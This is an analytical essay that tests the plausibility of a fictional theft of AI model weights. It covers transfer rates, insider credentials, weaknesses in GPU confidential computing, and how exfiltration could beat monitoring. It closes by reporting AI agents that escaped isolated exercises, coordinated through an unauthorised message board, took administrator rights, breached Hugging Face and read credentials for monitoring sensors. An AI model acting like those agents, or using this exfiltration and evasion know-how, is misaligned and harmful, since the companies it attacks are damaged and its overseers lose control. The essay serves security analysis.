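Distance makes a single connection slower, even on a line with plenty of capacity. Light travels about 200,000 kilometres a second in glass fibre, and a signal takes roughly 150 milliseconds to go from California to China and back. More capacity doesn't shorten that time. IEEE ComSoc compares KT's higher-capacity line to a motorway with more lanes but the same speed limit.

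The delay matters because of the way TCP works. The sender transmits a certain amount of data, called the window, and then has to wait until the receiver confirms that it has arrived. This gives an upper limit for each connection:

- maximum rate = window ÷ round-trip time

To send 1 GB/s over a 150-millisecond round trip, a single TCP connection needs a 150 MB window. Under TCP's original limit of 64 kilobytes, the connection would carry 0.4 MB/s, and a 100 GB fragment would take more than two and a half days. A 6 MB window, more typical of a modern machine with ordinary settings, allows 40 MB/s and transfers the fragment in 42 minutes. If all 25 servers did this at once, they would send 1 GB/s in total and still finish well within two hours.

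Lost packets are a worse problem. Traditional versions of TCP treat a lost packet as a sign of congestion and slow down sharply, and they take longer to recover when the round trip is longer. By a textbook approximation, the rate is 1.22 × packet size ÷ (round-trip time × the square root of the share of packets lost). If one packet in 10,000 is lost on the way to China, a connection with standard packets drops to about 1.2 MB/s, and the fragment takes almost a day. Newer versions of TCP cope with losses much better, and large file transfers routinely use many connections in parallel. The public route into China is often congested, so it could delay badly prepared thieves by days, but a state's cyber force would presumably have tested its route beforehand. A modern undersea cable can carry over 100 Tbit/s, so capacity under the ocean is not a difficulty.

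The relays in the scene remove most of the remaining difficulty. A relay is a computer along the route that receives the data and passes it on. A relay near the data centre makes the first leg short, and TCP runs fast over short distances. If a relay forwards the data as it arrives, it adds almost no time, and the slowest leg limits the overall speed. If it stores all the data before forwarding it, each leg adds its full transfer time, for example 48 minutes for 2.5 TB at 7 Gbit/s.

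Those extra minutes don't count towards the scene's two hours, which end when the last byte leaves the data centre. After that, OpenBrain can't stop the transfer by cutting its own connection. The leg across the Pacific could take a week without changing the outcome, as long as nobody found and seized the relays.

The receiving end also limits the transfer speed. Google Cloud's *Network bandwidth* lists a cap on traffic from outside of 30 Gbit/s or 1.8 million packets a second for each rented machine, whichever is reached first (on some types, for each network card). With standard internet packets of 1,500 bytes, the packet limit is reached first, at about 22 Gbit/s. At that speed, one machine could receive about 2.5 TB in a quarter of an hour. The night-time escape in Gwern's story also needs about 22 Gbit/s, so it is just about possible.

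Storing the data is easy at these speeds. Two ordinary hard disks can together write the 0.35 GB/s needed to steal 2.5 TB in two hours, and one server-grade solid-state drive can usually write 1 GB/s. Only the version with 25 servers sending at once needs a dozen or more fast drives or several receiving machines, which would be a modest expense for an intelligence service.

### How slow the exit would have to be

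Where outbound data is not capped, bandwidth is not the main limit on how quickly the weights could be stolen. A 2.5 TB transfer would take more than two hours only if some stage before the first relay held the total rate below 2.8 Gbit/s. The slowest stage that has been measured, Ray's object store, runs at 10 Gbit/s between a single pair of machines. The two-hour figure therefore depends almost entirely on how quickly the attackers can get into the servers.

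The same holds if the AI Futures Project underestimated the file's size. Its own forecast implies 18 TB for a 16-bit model in February 2027, and transferring that in two hours takes 20 Gbit/s, a fifth of a 100 Gbit/s exit. The result changes only at much lower speeds. At 1 Gbit/s, which many homes have, the 2.5 TB file takes five and a half hours, and at 100 Mbit/s it takes more than two days. An AI data centre's exit will be that slow only if its owner has deliberately limited it.

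## What an insider's credentials would unlock

The attackers get into the 25 servers with the "admin credentials" of an OpenBrain employee. A credential is anything that proves a user's identity to a computer, such as a password, a digital certificate or a physical security key. An administrator is a user with the right to change how a system works. A large AI laboratory runs many systems, and an administrator of one may not administer the others.

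### Five kinds of administrator

Laboratories divide these roles in different ways, but a typical division looks like this:

| Administrator of | What the role controls | What is still missing for a readable copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud account | Machines, storage and network rules | The right to decrypt the stored weights |
| The cluster scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines | Which programs run where | Permission for those programs to load the weights |
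| The physical server | The hardware and the software closest to it | Entry to the protected area, if the server uses confidential computing |
| The protected area on the server | The software that runs the model | Nothing |
| The key-management system | Who may use which decryption keys | The encrypted file |

If a laboratory gives these roles to different people, most of them can't get the weights alone. In practice the roles are often less separate, because the systems depend on each other. An inference server has to decrypt the weights to use them, so anyone who decides what software runs on it may have access to the weights without requesting a key. Fast-growing companies also tend to give several roles to the same few engineers, so that someone can fix an outage at night.

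The Agent-2 theft requires someone with access rights to the protected area on all 25 servers. The hard part is getting into that area on any server. Doing so on all 25 adds little difficulty, because operators usually group servers that run the same model and manage them together.

### Safeguards against a single insider

Security teams have five standard ways to limit what one employee can do:

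- Least privilege means giving employees only the rights that their work requires. A researcher can then send questions to a model without being able to copy it.
- Two-person approval means that a second authorised employee has to confirm a sensitive request.
- A hardware security key is a small device that the employee must have at hand to log in. Unlike a password, it can't be typed into a fake login page.
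- Short-lived access expires after some hours, and the employee then has to request it again.
- Separate key custody means that the people who run the servers don't control the decryption keys.

How well these controls work depends on whether the insider is willing, coerced or unwitting. A hardware key protects an unwitting employee whose password the attackers have stolen, but a willing or coerced one can simply use the key. Short-lived access does little against a two-hour theft, which fits easily into an ordinary maintenance session, but it does stop attackers from using logins they collected months earlier. Separate key custody protects the weights in storage, but the attackers in the scene target running servers, which have already decrypted the weights. Two-person approval is the biggest obstacle to the plan, because the attackers then need a second accomplice or a colleague who approves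 requests without reading them.

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they use some of these controls. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) and listed two-person authorisation for access to weights among more than 100 security controls. In June 2024, OpenAI said that access to the storage holding its research weights required approval from several people, and that sensitive administrator rights expired after a set time. Neither company said how many people could still get access.

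Anthropic's 2025 standard also excluded two threats that the Agent-2 theft combines: insiders who already have access to the systems that process the weights, and a state that recruits employees in an operation aimed at the company.

### How many people could do it

*AI 2027* gives no estimate of how many OpenBrain employees could copy the weights. The 2,000 people with privileged access in December 2026, about 20 of them compromised, are people who know about the research. Dean defines privileged access as authorised access to more than 10 per cent of the most useful 20 kilobytes of sensitive information from the past 30 days. The threshold is therefore two kilobytes, less than a page of text. A researcher who knows about a new training method counts even with no rights over the servers, while a server administrator who could copy the whole model may not count if they don't follow the research.

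Dean also assumes that about 1,000 employees of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could interact with model weights in their daily research in December 2024, which is closer to the number relevant to the scene. But employees can run experiments on weights without having permission to send them anywhere. Dean expects OpenBrain to cut the number of people with access to its secrets to about 200 during 2027 and then to about 100, partly because of the theft.

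The chance that the attackers have the right insider depends heavily on how many administrators there are. If each of n administrators is compromised with probability c, independently of the others, then:

- chance of at least one compromised administrator = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

With Dean's peak rate of 1 per cent, this gives:

| Administrators who could reach the weights | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance that at least two are |
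|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 200 | 87% | 60% |
| 1,000 | Almost certain | Almost certain |

The last column shows why two-person approval works much better in a small group. With 10 administrators, it reduces the risk by a factor of more than 20, but with 200, by less than a third.

These percentages are probably too low for the small groups, because an intelligence service would concentrate on the ten people who matter rather than recruit at random. Dean's rate also covers only spies and people under coercion, whereas the scene allows for an unwitting insider, whom the attackers would only need to deceive. But a laboratory can vet ten people much more carefully than 2,000. So it is plausible that China has a suitable insider in early 2027, but the estimate of 20 compromised employees is not good evidence for it.

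### How the protected area works

Computers in data centres usually run virtual machines, which are software-defined computers that share one physical machine. A program called the hypervisor creates them and divides the hardware between them, and whoever controls it can normally read everything in their memory. Confidential computing prevents this by having the CPU encrypt a confidential virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. Companies can then process secret data on rented computers without having to trust the owner.

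AI chips complicate this because the data has to leave the CPU. As *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) explains, an untrusted hypervisor could otherwise read whatever passes between the CPU and the AI chip. Nvidia first offered a solution with its H100 chip, but has published few details. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the design by intercepting the traffic between Nvidia's software and an H100. Their account of how data such as model weights gets to the chip has five steps:

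1. The driver, the software that operates the chip, runs inside the confidential virtual machine. It agrees on a master secret with a security processor on the chip. From this secret, both sides derive temporary session keys, 44 in all on an H100, with different keys for different tasks and directions.
2. The chip switches on a firewall that blocks the rest of the server from its protected memory and most of its controls.
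3. The virtual machine checks a signed report that the chip is genuine and runs approved software. This check is called attestation.
4. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the data with a session key and places it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both sides can reach.
5. The chip fetches the data, decrypts it and keeps it in plain form in its protected memory, because it can't calculate with encrypted numbers.

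Data returning from the chip takes the same path in reverse. The chip encrypts it, and the software in the virtual machine decrypts it.

Different people can therefore read the weights at different points:

| Where the weights are | Their form | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|
| The link and the staging buffer | Encrypted with a session key | Only the virtual machine and the chip, though an administrator of the physical server can copy the encrypted data |
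| The chip's memory | Plain, on an H100 | Programs that the virtual machine runs on the chip |
| The virtual machine's memory | Encrypted by the CPU, but plain to software inside | Whoever controls the virtual machine |

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by acting as an attacker who controls the physical server. They tried to read about 4.2 million locations in the chip's control area, and 99.78 per cent of the attempts returned zero. But 1,042 locations still returned values, and the researchers asked Nvidia what those locations are for.

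Gu and colleagues couldn't observe the route that matters most for this theft, because weights travel through CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips, and important parts of CUDA are closed to outsiders. They infer that CUDA encrypts the weights on the link, because the rest of the design requires it. The inference is reasonable but weaker evidence than a measurement.

### The "private (symmetric Diffie-Hellman) key"

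This is the scenario's name for the key that the attackers take along with the encrypted weights. Diffie-Hellman is a method by which two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can listen to. The simplest version goes like this:

1. Both parties openly agree on a prime number p and a base g, for example 23 and 5.
2. One party picks a private number a, for example 6, and sends the remainder of gᵃ divided by p. Here that is 8.
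3. The other picks a private number b, for example 15, and sends the remainder of gᵇ divided by p, which is 19.
4. Each raises the number it received to the power of its own private number and again takes the remainder. Both get 2, which is their shared secret.

An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19, but needs 6 or 15 to compute the shared secret. Finding either is easy with numbers this small but infeasible with the huge ones used in practice. The two parties then turn the secret into symmetric keys, which both encrypt and decrypt. SPDM, the standard protocol that Nvidia uses to set up its session keys, normally relies on a modern form of this exchange.

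The phrase in the scene therefore confuses the private numbers with the symmetric keys. The parties never send the private numbers, a and b, and can delete them after the exchange. The exchange produces the symmetric keys, which the thieves would need to read data they copied from the link. This is only a mistake in wording, because the virtual machine's driver holds the session keys and the attackers control the virtual machine.

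They would also need more than one key, which the scenario's later phrase "private key(s)" allows for. Each chip establishes its own secret, and a 100 GB fragment occupies about three of the 72 chips in a rack, so the 25 fragments involve about 75 chips. Even 44 keys of 32 bytes from each chip would total only about 0.1 MB.

A larger mistake is that the scene treats the data as staying encrypted all the way from the chip's memory to the outside. The session keys protect data only between the chip and the virtual machine, where software decrypts it on arrival. If the data then goes out over the network, software normally encrypts it again with different keys, for instance with TLS, the protocol behind secure websites. The theft would therefore be simpler than the AI Futures Project imagines, because an intruder who controls the virtual machine can already read the data there and doesn't need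 to steal the session keys. Decryption shouldn't raise an alarm either, because it happens all the time. Reading an entire model back from the chips would be unusual, because weights normally travel only towards them, but it would be just as unusual if the weights stayed encrypted.

### What would stop the plan

A much more important assumption in the scene is that the insider's rights include control of the confidential virtual machine. Confidential computing exists to keep the physical server's administrators out of that machine, and Gu and colleagues list system administrators among the people the design does not trust. An insider who runs the physical servers could copy encrypted data but would have no keys to read it, so the theft would fail.

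Confidential computing does not stop an insider who runs the software inside the virtual machine. It was built to protect a cloud customer from the owner of the servers, and OpenBrain's insider is on the customer's side. Gu and colleagues write that any compromise of the virtual machine effectively undermines the AI chip's protection as well, because the machine holds the sensitive data before the chip does and has full rights to configure the chip.

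A laboratory can avoid having such insiders. It can build the virtual machine so that no one can log in, and have the key-management system release the key for the weights only to a machine that proves, by attestation, that it runs exactly the approved software. An employee who wanted to change that software would need the approval of the colleagues who review changes. This is an obvious way to strengthen Nvidia's product, and the scene works only if OpenBrain's "bolstered version" leaves it out or the attackers have found a way around it.

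The choice of hardware is also doubtful. Nvidia's protection requires a CPU that supports confidential virtual machines, and Gu and colleagues give Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV as examples of the technology. The GB300 rack uses Nvidia's own Grace CPU, which has neither. In January 2026 Nvidia presented the next generation, Vera Rubin NVL72, as the first rack-scale system with its confidential computing, which implies that the GB300 rack lacked it. OpenBrain would have needed a special version or gone without the protection. Without it, an administrator of the physical server could reach the weights too, which would help the thieves.

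The scene's GB300 chips are newer than the H100, which researchers have studied most. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves its memory and its direct links to other chips unencrypted, and that the B100, from the same Blackwell generation as the GB300, encrypts both. The scene's "plaintext weights in memory" therefore describes an H100 better. The difference hardly matters for this theft, because memory encryption mainly stops people who tamper with the hardware, and software authorized to use the chip still gets readable data.

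### Flaws found in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in confidential computing, mostly on the CPU side. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen security studies of the AMD and Intel technologies, six of them from 2025 or 2026. The manufacturers can fix many of these flaws by updating the processor's built-in software, but only if the server owner installs the updates in time.

The researchers' own tests of the H100 found smaller leaks. Several of the six data routes they examined expose information about the traffic, such as its timing or the state of a queue, while the contents stay encrypted. In some cases an attacker might be able to interfere with the order of operations. None of these leaks gave the researchers a model's weights, and they reported all of the leaks to Nvidia.

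Such flaws would matter most to an insider whose credentials control the physical server but not the confidential virtual machine. A state could have an unpublished flaw ready for this case, but it would have to find the flaw and test it on the same hardware beforehand. That could take months but would add little to the two hours. The research therefore makes the protection less certain but not worthless, and a laboratory that relies on this protection alone is taking a risk.

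### The Cathedral intrusion

An intrusion at Anthropic in October 2026 shows that getting into a company is different from getting to its weights. Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to look for weaknesses under Anthropic's bug bounty programme. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the agents found ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages in less than 12 hours. They got in through business software from other companies. Some of the messages discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

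Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including some basic user account records. It said they had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights, and that they had earlier spent several days trying and failing to break into its own software. An Anthropic representative told the press that the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off the access the same day (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

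The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral says there is a severe gap between the new methods of attack and the defences of America's most sensitive technology companies, and that it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, broke the rules of the programme and did not disclose everything it had done. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the Washington Post, also includes the view of an outsider, Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition. He thought that the researchers found a significant problem, that outside software is a difficult risk for every company, and that Anthropic could have managed it better.

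According to Anthropic, the systems around the weights held up better than the business software. But the case didn't fully test them, because Cathedral says it limited what it touched. Nobody knows how far a hostile group could have gone from the same position with more time. A spy would also want account records and internal messages, to find out who administers the inference servers and how to approach them. An intrusion like this one could therefore be part of preparing to steal weights, even though it stops far short of reaching them.

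### When the two hours begin

Before they compromise the first server and the two hours begin, the attackers need to have:

- recruited, coerced or deceived the right employee
- learned which rights open the servers, and who approves their use
- found a way past the confidential virtual machine, if the employee's rights don't extend into it
- set up the relays and the storage at the other end
- rehearsed the operation, ideally on similar machines

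With all this done, two hours is enough. Even the 42-minute schedule, in which the servers take turns, leaves 78 minutes for everything else. If the attackers had to deal with the 25 servers one by one before copying anything, they would have about three minutes for each. That is tight for a person working by hand but easy for a prepared program, and administrators of large groups of servers rarely work on them individually.

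How credible the figure is depends on what the attackers start with:

| What the attackers start with | Under two hours from the first server? | Under two hours from first contact with the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials for the confidential virtual machines, no second approval | Yes | Yes, if they already know the systems well |
| The same, but with two-person approval | Yes, if the second person is an accomplice or careless | Only if the approval comes quickly |
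| Credentials for the physical servers only | Only with a flaw prepared in advance | No |
| No credentials | Possible after long preparation | No |

Without valid credentials, the attackers first have to work their way from some outer system to the servers, and Cathedral's agents took up to 12 hours just to reach the business software. AI agents are getting better at this kind of work. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts how, in July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the production systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Faster agents could shorten the preparation from months to weeks or days, but the two-hour theft would still need an administrator with the necessary rights, and a careful laboratory's administrators don't have them.

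## Whether monitoring would notice and stop the transfer in time

If the attackers have such an administrator, OpenBrain can still stop the theft by cutting the connection before the last fragment leaves. Ordinary monitoring tools can easily detect a 2.5 TB transfer, but they may do so only after it has finished. Most also alert a person instead of blocking the transfer themselves.

### What a network monitor records

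Most network monitoring works with summaries. A router, the machine that forwards data between networks, groups packets into flows, each of which is the traffic between a program on one computer and a program on another. For each flow, the router records the two addresses, the start and end times, and the number of packets and bytes. The record is like an itemised phone bill, which lists who called whom and for how long but not what they said. Encryption hides the contents of the weights but not the number of bytes, so it doesn't hide the theft from this kind of monitoring.

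Flow records arrive with a delay. A router finishes a record when the connection ends or after a set interval, commonly one to thirty minutes. Amazon's cloud by default puts up to ten minutes of traffic into one record and takes several more minutes to deliver it. A fragment can leave in 100 seconds, so it may be gone before the first record of it arrives.

To save work, many routers on busy lines examine only a sample of packets, such as one in 10,000. This hardly helps the thieves, because a 100 GB fragment consists of about 67 million standard packets. The sample would include about 6,700 of them, enough to estimate the fragment's size to within a few per cent. Sampling is much more likely to miss a few kilobytes of algorithmic secrets.

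Monitoring software compares the records with a baseline, the normal range for a given machine, destination and time of day. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the yearly report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, recommends looking for departures from a baseline because attackers now change their tools and addresses too quickly for lists of known threats to be enough.

Whether the attackers' speed limit helps them depends on the baseline. 1 GB/s is only 1 per cent of the data centre's outbound capacity, but it is far more than a single inference server normally sends. If 1,000 servers share the 0.2 GB/s of text in a million simultaneous answers, each sends 0.2 MB/s, or perhaps 2 MB/s with accompanying data. A server sending 1 GB/s would then be at 500 times its normal rate, and even a third of that speed would be more than 150 times normal. The servers also handle new weights every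 day, but that traffic is inbound.

Hundreds of gigabytes a day often flow in and out of an inference provider's data centres, according to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. At that rate, the stolen file equals several days of traffic.

The data's destination can be an even better clue than its volume. An inference server normally exchanges data with only a few kinds of machine, such as those that pass on users' requests and those that store files, so a connection to anything else is suspicious even if the transfer is slow. The relays in the scene hide that the data is going to China, but they are still unfamiliar addresses. They help the thieves avoid notice only if OpenBrain lets its servers contact a wide range of outside machines, such as any machine at a large cloud provider.

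### From an alert to a cut-off

After monitoring raises an alert, somebody has to read it and work out whether the traffic is a theft, a misconfigured backup or a colleague's experiment. To stop the transfer, that person then needs the authority to disconnect servers that the whole company's research depends on, or has to reach someone who has it.

The evidence may also be scattered. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) draws on more than 750 major incidents that the security company investigated. In many of them, the logs contained signs of the attack, but defenders had to piece them together from several disconnected sources while the attack was going on.

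An automatic cut-off avoids this delay. A firewall can count the bytes that each server sends and close the connection within seconds if the total passes a limit, but it sometimes disconnects a healthy server. If the software checks 1,000 servers once a minute, it makes 1.44 million checks a day. With one false alarm in every 100,000 checks, it would disconnect a server by mistake about 14 times a day. Companies therefore often set their rules to raise alerts but not block traffic. A rule that requires two signs together, such as a huge volume and an unfamiliar destination, makes far fewer mistakes, so companies can more easily trust it to block traffic.

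The cut-off also has to run where the intruder can't disable it. Anyone with administrator access to the inference servers can switch off monitoring software on them, but a different team usually runs the firewall at the network's exit.

### The race between the copy and the cut-off

Whether the thieves get the whole file depends on three times:

- the theft succeeds if transfer time < detection time + response time

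Detection time runs from the first byte leaving to the alert, and response time from the alert to the cut-off. If the transfer runs at a steady speed and the defenders stop it partway:

- share of the file already gone = (detection time + response time) ÷ transfer time

The table applies this to three versions of the Agent-2 transfer. The defenders' times are illustrative.

| Defence | Detection plus response | All 25 servers at once, 100 seconds | One server after another, 42 minutes | Spread over two hours |
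|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic block, firewall counts bytes | 10 seconds | 10% gone | 0.4% gone | 0.1% gone |
| Automatic block, one-minute flow records | 2 minutes | All gone | 5% gone | 2% gone |
| Person on duty with authority to disconnect | 35 minutes | All gone | 84% gone | 29% gone |
| Person on call who has to investigate first | 60 minutes | All gone | All gone | 50% gone |

A human responder could not stop a 100-second transfer in time, whether of one fragment or all 25. In the 42-minute version, a very alert person could save the last few fragments. Over two hours, the defenders have a reasonable chance if the alert comes early. The fastest automatic block stops the transfer in time in every case, and the slower one fails only when all the servers send at once. Sending that way uses a quarter of the data centre's outbound bandwidth, so the thieves can beat most defences only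 by making the transfer very conspicuous.

Blocking a few fragments may not be enough, because researchers have removed whole layers from open models and recovered much of the lost ability with further training. A state with large data centres could try the same with 24 fragments out of 25. The defenders would need to stop the transfer early to be confident that the stolen part was useless.

The last column assumes that the thieves spend the whole two hours copying. If they spend 115 minutes breaking in and five minutes copying, anyone relying on traffic alerts will react too late, but the company will have almost two hours to notice the break-in. One employee's account gaining access to 25 protected servers is unusual at most companies, and an alert about logins or changed access rights could come well before copying starts.

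### Fast, intermediate and slow leaks

Rinberg and colleagues divide weight thefts into three groups by speed:

- A fast leak finishes before people can intervene. Their example is 10,000 compromised servers that each send a ten-thousandth of the weights at the same time.
- An intermediate leak takes days or weeks, which gives an incident-response team time to detect it and perhaps stop it.
- A slow leak takes months or years, and the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it.

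The Agent-2 theft is a fast leak with 25 servers instead of 10,000. If a slow leak took until the autumn, the copy would be worth little in the race between the two countries, because in *AI 2027* OpenBrain develops the much better Agent-3 only a month after the theft.

Rinberg and colleagues argue that any detection scheme forces a thief either to move quickly and risk getting caught or to send too little at a time for the scheme to detect. They study the second option, in which a thief hides the weights in the model's ordinary answers.

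Whether a transfer counts as fast or intermediate depends on how quickly the defender can respond. A two-hour transfer is fast if the laboratory needs three hours to reach a decision, but not if its firewall can act in ten seconds. The scene therefore depends on OpenBrain's organisation as well as its network, because it assumes that deciding to disconnect takes longer than the transfer.

### Two apparent contradictions in the scene

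*AI 2027* describes the thefts as fast but not covert, although the attackers limit each server's transfer speed to avoid a spike in traffic. They also fool or disable live monitoring, but a copy of Agent-1 that monitors traffic still detects the transfer and raises the alarm.

The first contradiction disappears if the attackers only need to delay detection until the transfer is complete. They expect to get only one chance, so they don't need to hide the theft afterwards. Slowing the transfer from each server could keep the total below the level that triggers an immediate alert at the exit. A more thorough check that combines the records of many servers would find the pattern later.

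The second could involve two separate systems. "Live monitoring" may mean software on the servers that can react at once, which the insider has the rights to switch off. Agent-1 may work from records from routers elsewhere in the building, where those rights don't apply. It might even react because 25 monitoring programs suddenly stopped reporting.

This is the most charitable reading, and it makes the scene consistent. It still requires the attackers to know the alert thresholds and which records they can't reach, though a well-placed insider could tell them. It also assumes OpenBrain has no immediate alert on each server's own volume, because a server at several hundred times its normal level would trigger one.

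The oddest part of the scene is that OpenBrain has apparently given Agent-1 no power to close a connection after the transfer is detected, even though Agent-1 can presumably read a traffic record in seconds. That seems careless for a company whose AI does most of its research, but OpenAI had a similar gap in the summer of 2026.

### What incident responders have measured

Palo Alto Networks' *2025 Unit 42 Incident Response Report* (2025) covers break-ins the company investigated, most of them from 2024. Intruders took data in under five hours in a quarter of incidents and in under one hour in a fifth. A year later the company reported 72 minutes for "the fastest cases". KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) says this figure is for the fastest quarter of intrusions, down from 285 minutes, in cases from October 2024 to September 2025.

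Palo Alto Networks describes this as a fourfold acceleration, which makes the change look larger than it was. In the earlier cases, about 20 per cent of thefts had happened within an hour and 25 per cent within five hours. The share within 72 minutes therefore rose from between 20 and 25 per cent to 25 per cent, an increase of at most five percentage points.

These figures show that a theft within two hours of entry is not unusual. As in the Agent-2 theft, weaknesses in logins and access rights played a material part in nearly 90 per cent of the 2026 report's cases. But the times run from entry to the theft of any amount of data, and taking a folder of contracts in 72 minutes is much easier than taking 2.5 TB from protected servers.

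The figures on discovery are far worse for the defenders. Kutscher reports that in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median intruder was inside for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities and are thus insiders placed by a state. Mandiant (2026) attributes the overall rise largely to these two groups.

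Only 52 per cent of the victims first found evidence of the intrusion themselves, up from 43 per cent in 2024. Some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, so the records of how those intruders got in no longer existed.

This supports the least dramatic part of the *AI 2027* account, in which Chinese intelligence sits inside OpenBrain unnoticed for years. It is less informative about the two-hour theft, because Mandiant measures how long intruders can stay while mostly keeping quiet, and a sudden transfer of 2.5 TB is conspicuous. A laboratory should also watch its weights much more closely than an average company watches its network. Still, OpenBrain detects the theft of its most valuable file the same morning, which is much better than most victims do.

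### Large thefts on record

Victims seldom publish both how much data was copied and how long the copying took. The cases below are among the better documented, but some of the numbers come from the thieves or from official estimates with wide ranges.

| Theft | Volume | Duration | Average rate | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA files, Harold Martin | About 50 TB | About 20 years | 0.08 MB/s | Up to 20 years |
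| CIA hacking tools, 2016 | 0.18–34 TB | About an hour, according to prosecutors | 50 MB/s at the lower volume | About a year |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | 4–6 TB, according to the thieves | Up to four days | At least 12–17 MB/s | Up to four days |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | At least 0.7 GB | About two and a half days | At least 3 KB/s | Days |
| Agent-2, in the scene | 2.5 TB | Under two hours | At least 350 MB/s | The same morning |

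The CIA case is the closest to an insider theft by an administrator. In October 2017, the agency's WikiLeaks Task Force found that an employee had taken between 180 GB and 34 TB in the spring of 2016. The range is wide because the agency did not properly monitor the network's users. Employees shared administrator passwords, and the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. It learned of the loss only when WikiLeaks announced it in March 2017. The task force added that the CIA might still not have known if the thief had given the data to a foreign state instead of publishing it.

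A jury later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer. Prosecutors said he had copied backup files over about an hour in April 2016. The lower estimate of 180 GB fits that account better, because a portable drive of the time could write 100 to 200 MB a second and so hold that much data in half an hour or less. At those speeds, 34 TB would take two to four days. If the data did leave on a drive, network monitoring would not have detected it.

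Martin, a contractor at the National Security Agency, took secret material home over about two decades. In 2016 investigators seized roughly 50 TB of data from him, though not all of it was classified. That is twenty times the size of the Agent-2 file, but he took it so slowly that it would not have set off any volume alert.

The Change Healthcare theft is a better guide to network monitoring. The thieves entered the American health-payments company with stolen credentials on 12 February 2024 and copied data between 17 and 20 February. The company noticed on 21 February, when the thieves locked its systems to demand a ransom. No alarm stopped the copying, and if the thieves told the truth about the volume, they took more data than the Agent-2 file holds. But the copying took days, at roughly a twentieth of the speed the scene requires.

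None of these thefts matched both the volume and the speed of the Agent-2 operation. This is weak evidence against the scenario, because few victims have both terabytes worth stealing and a connection fast enough to send them in two hours. Thieves have taken several terabytes without anyone intervening, and victims often find out from the thief.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face involved far less data than a theft of model weights would, but it is the best-documented case of AI intruders moving quickly while a leading laboratory reacted slowly. The agents were supposed to be solving cybersecurity exercises in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700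 had joined the attack. The investigators, from the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the exercises were scored.

The technical report that OpenAI published on the incident gives exact times for many of the events:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials |
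| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server returns confidential data |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a production server |
| 12 July, early morning | Agents have administrator-level access in several clusters |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
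| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the exercises |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in |

The agents went from a single compromised program to administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's clusters in under 13 hours. They did this by trying many things at once. Hugging Face counts about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or more than 160 an hour, most of which failed. The company said that such agents increase both the speed of an attack and "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret" (Fortune, 2026).

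The intruders spread through Hugging Face's clusters over a weekend, and the company noticed the attack within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an AI system that sorts security alerts connected the relevant signals. The company then used AI to analyse the attackers' actions in hours instead of days. Afterwards it improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

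The defenders did little to end the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply on 12 July because many agents had reached the end of their runs, including all the central coordinators the investigators identified. The agents had also found little that helped them with the exercises.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to the exercises and found that agents were using an internal software service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July, after the service failed under the load, responders discovered that agents had controlled it as administrators, with rights they had held since 26 June. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the exercises on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet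 the next day.

The monitoring worked in June, but the people who read the alert drew the wrong conclusion. The exercises were about hacking, which gave them an innocent explanation. An insider who administers inference servers has an equally good one, because moving large files between machines is part of the job.

Acting on an alert can take hours. The alert of 19 July arrived at 5.03 on a Sunday morning at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, and the company began to stop the exercises 5 hours and 34 minutes later. During that time, agents read 956 secrets in a store of passwords and keys, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. One agent completed its assigned exercise three minutes before the shutdown began. At the average speed of a two-hour Agent-2 theft, about 7 TB could have been transferred out in the same period, which is nearly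 three copies of the file.

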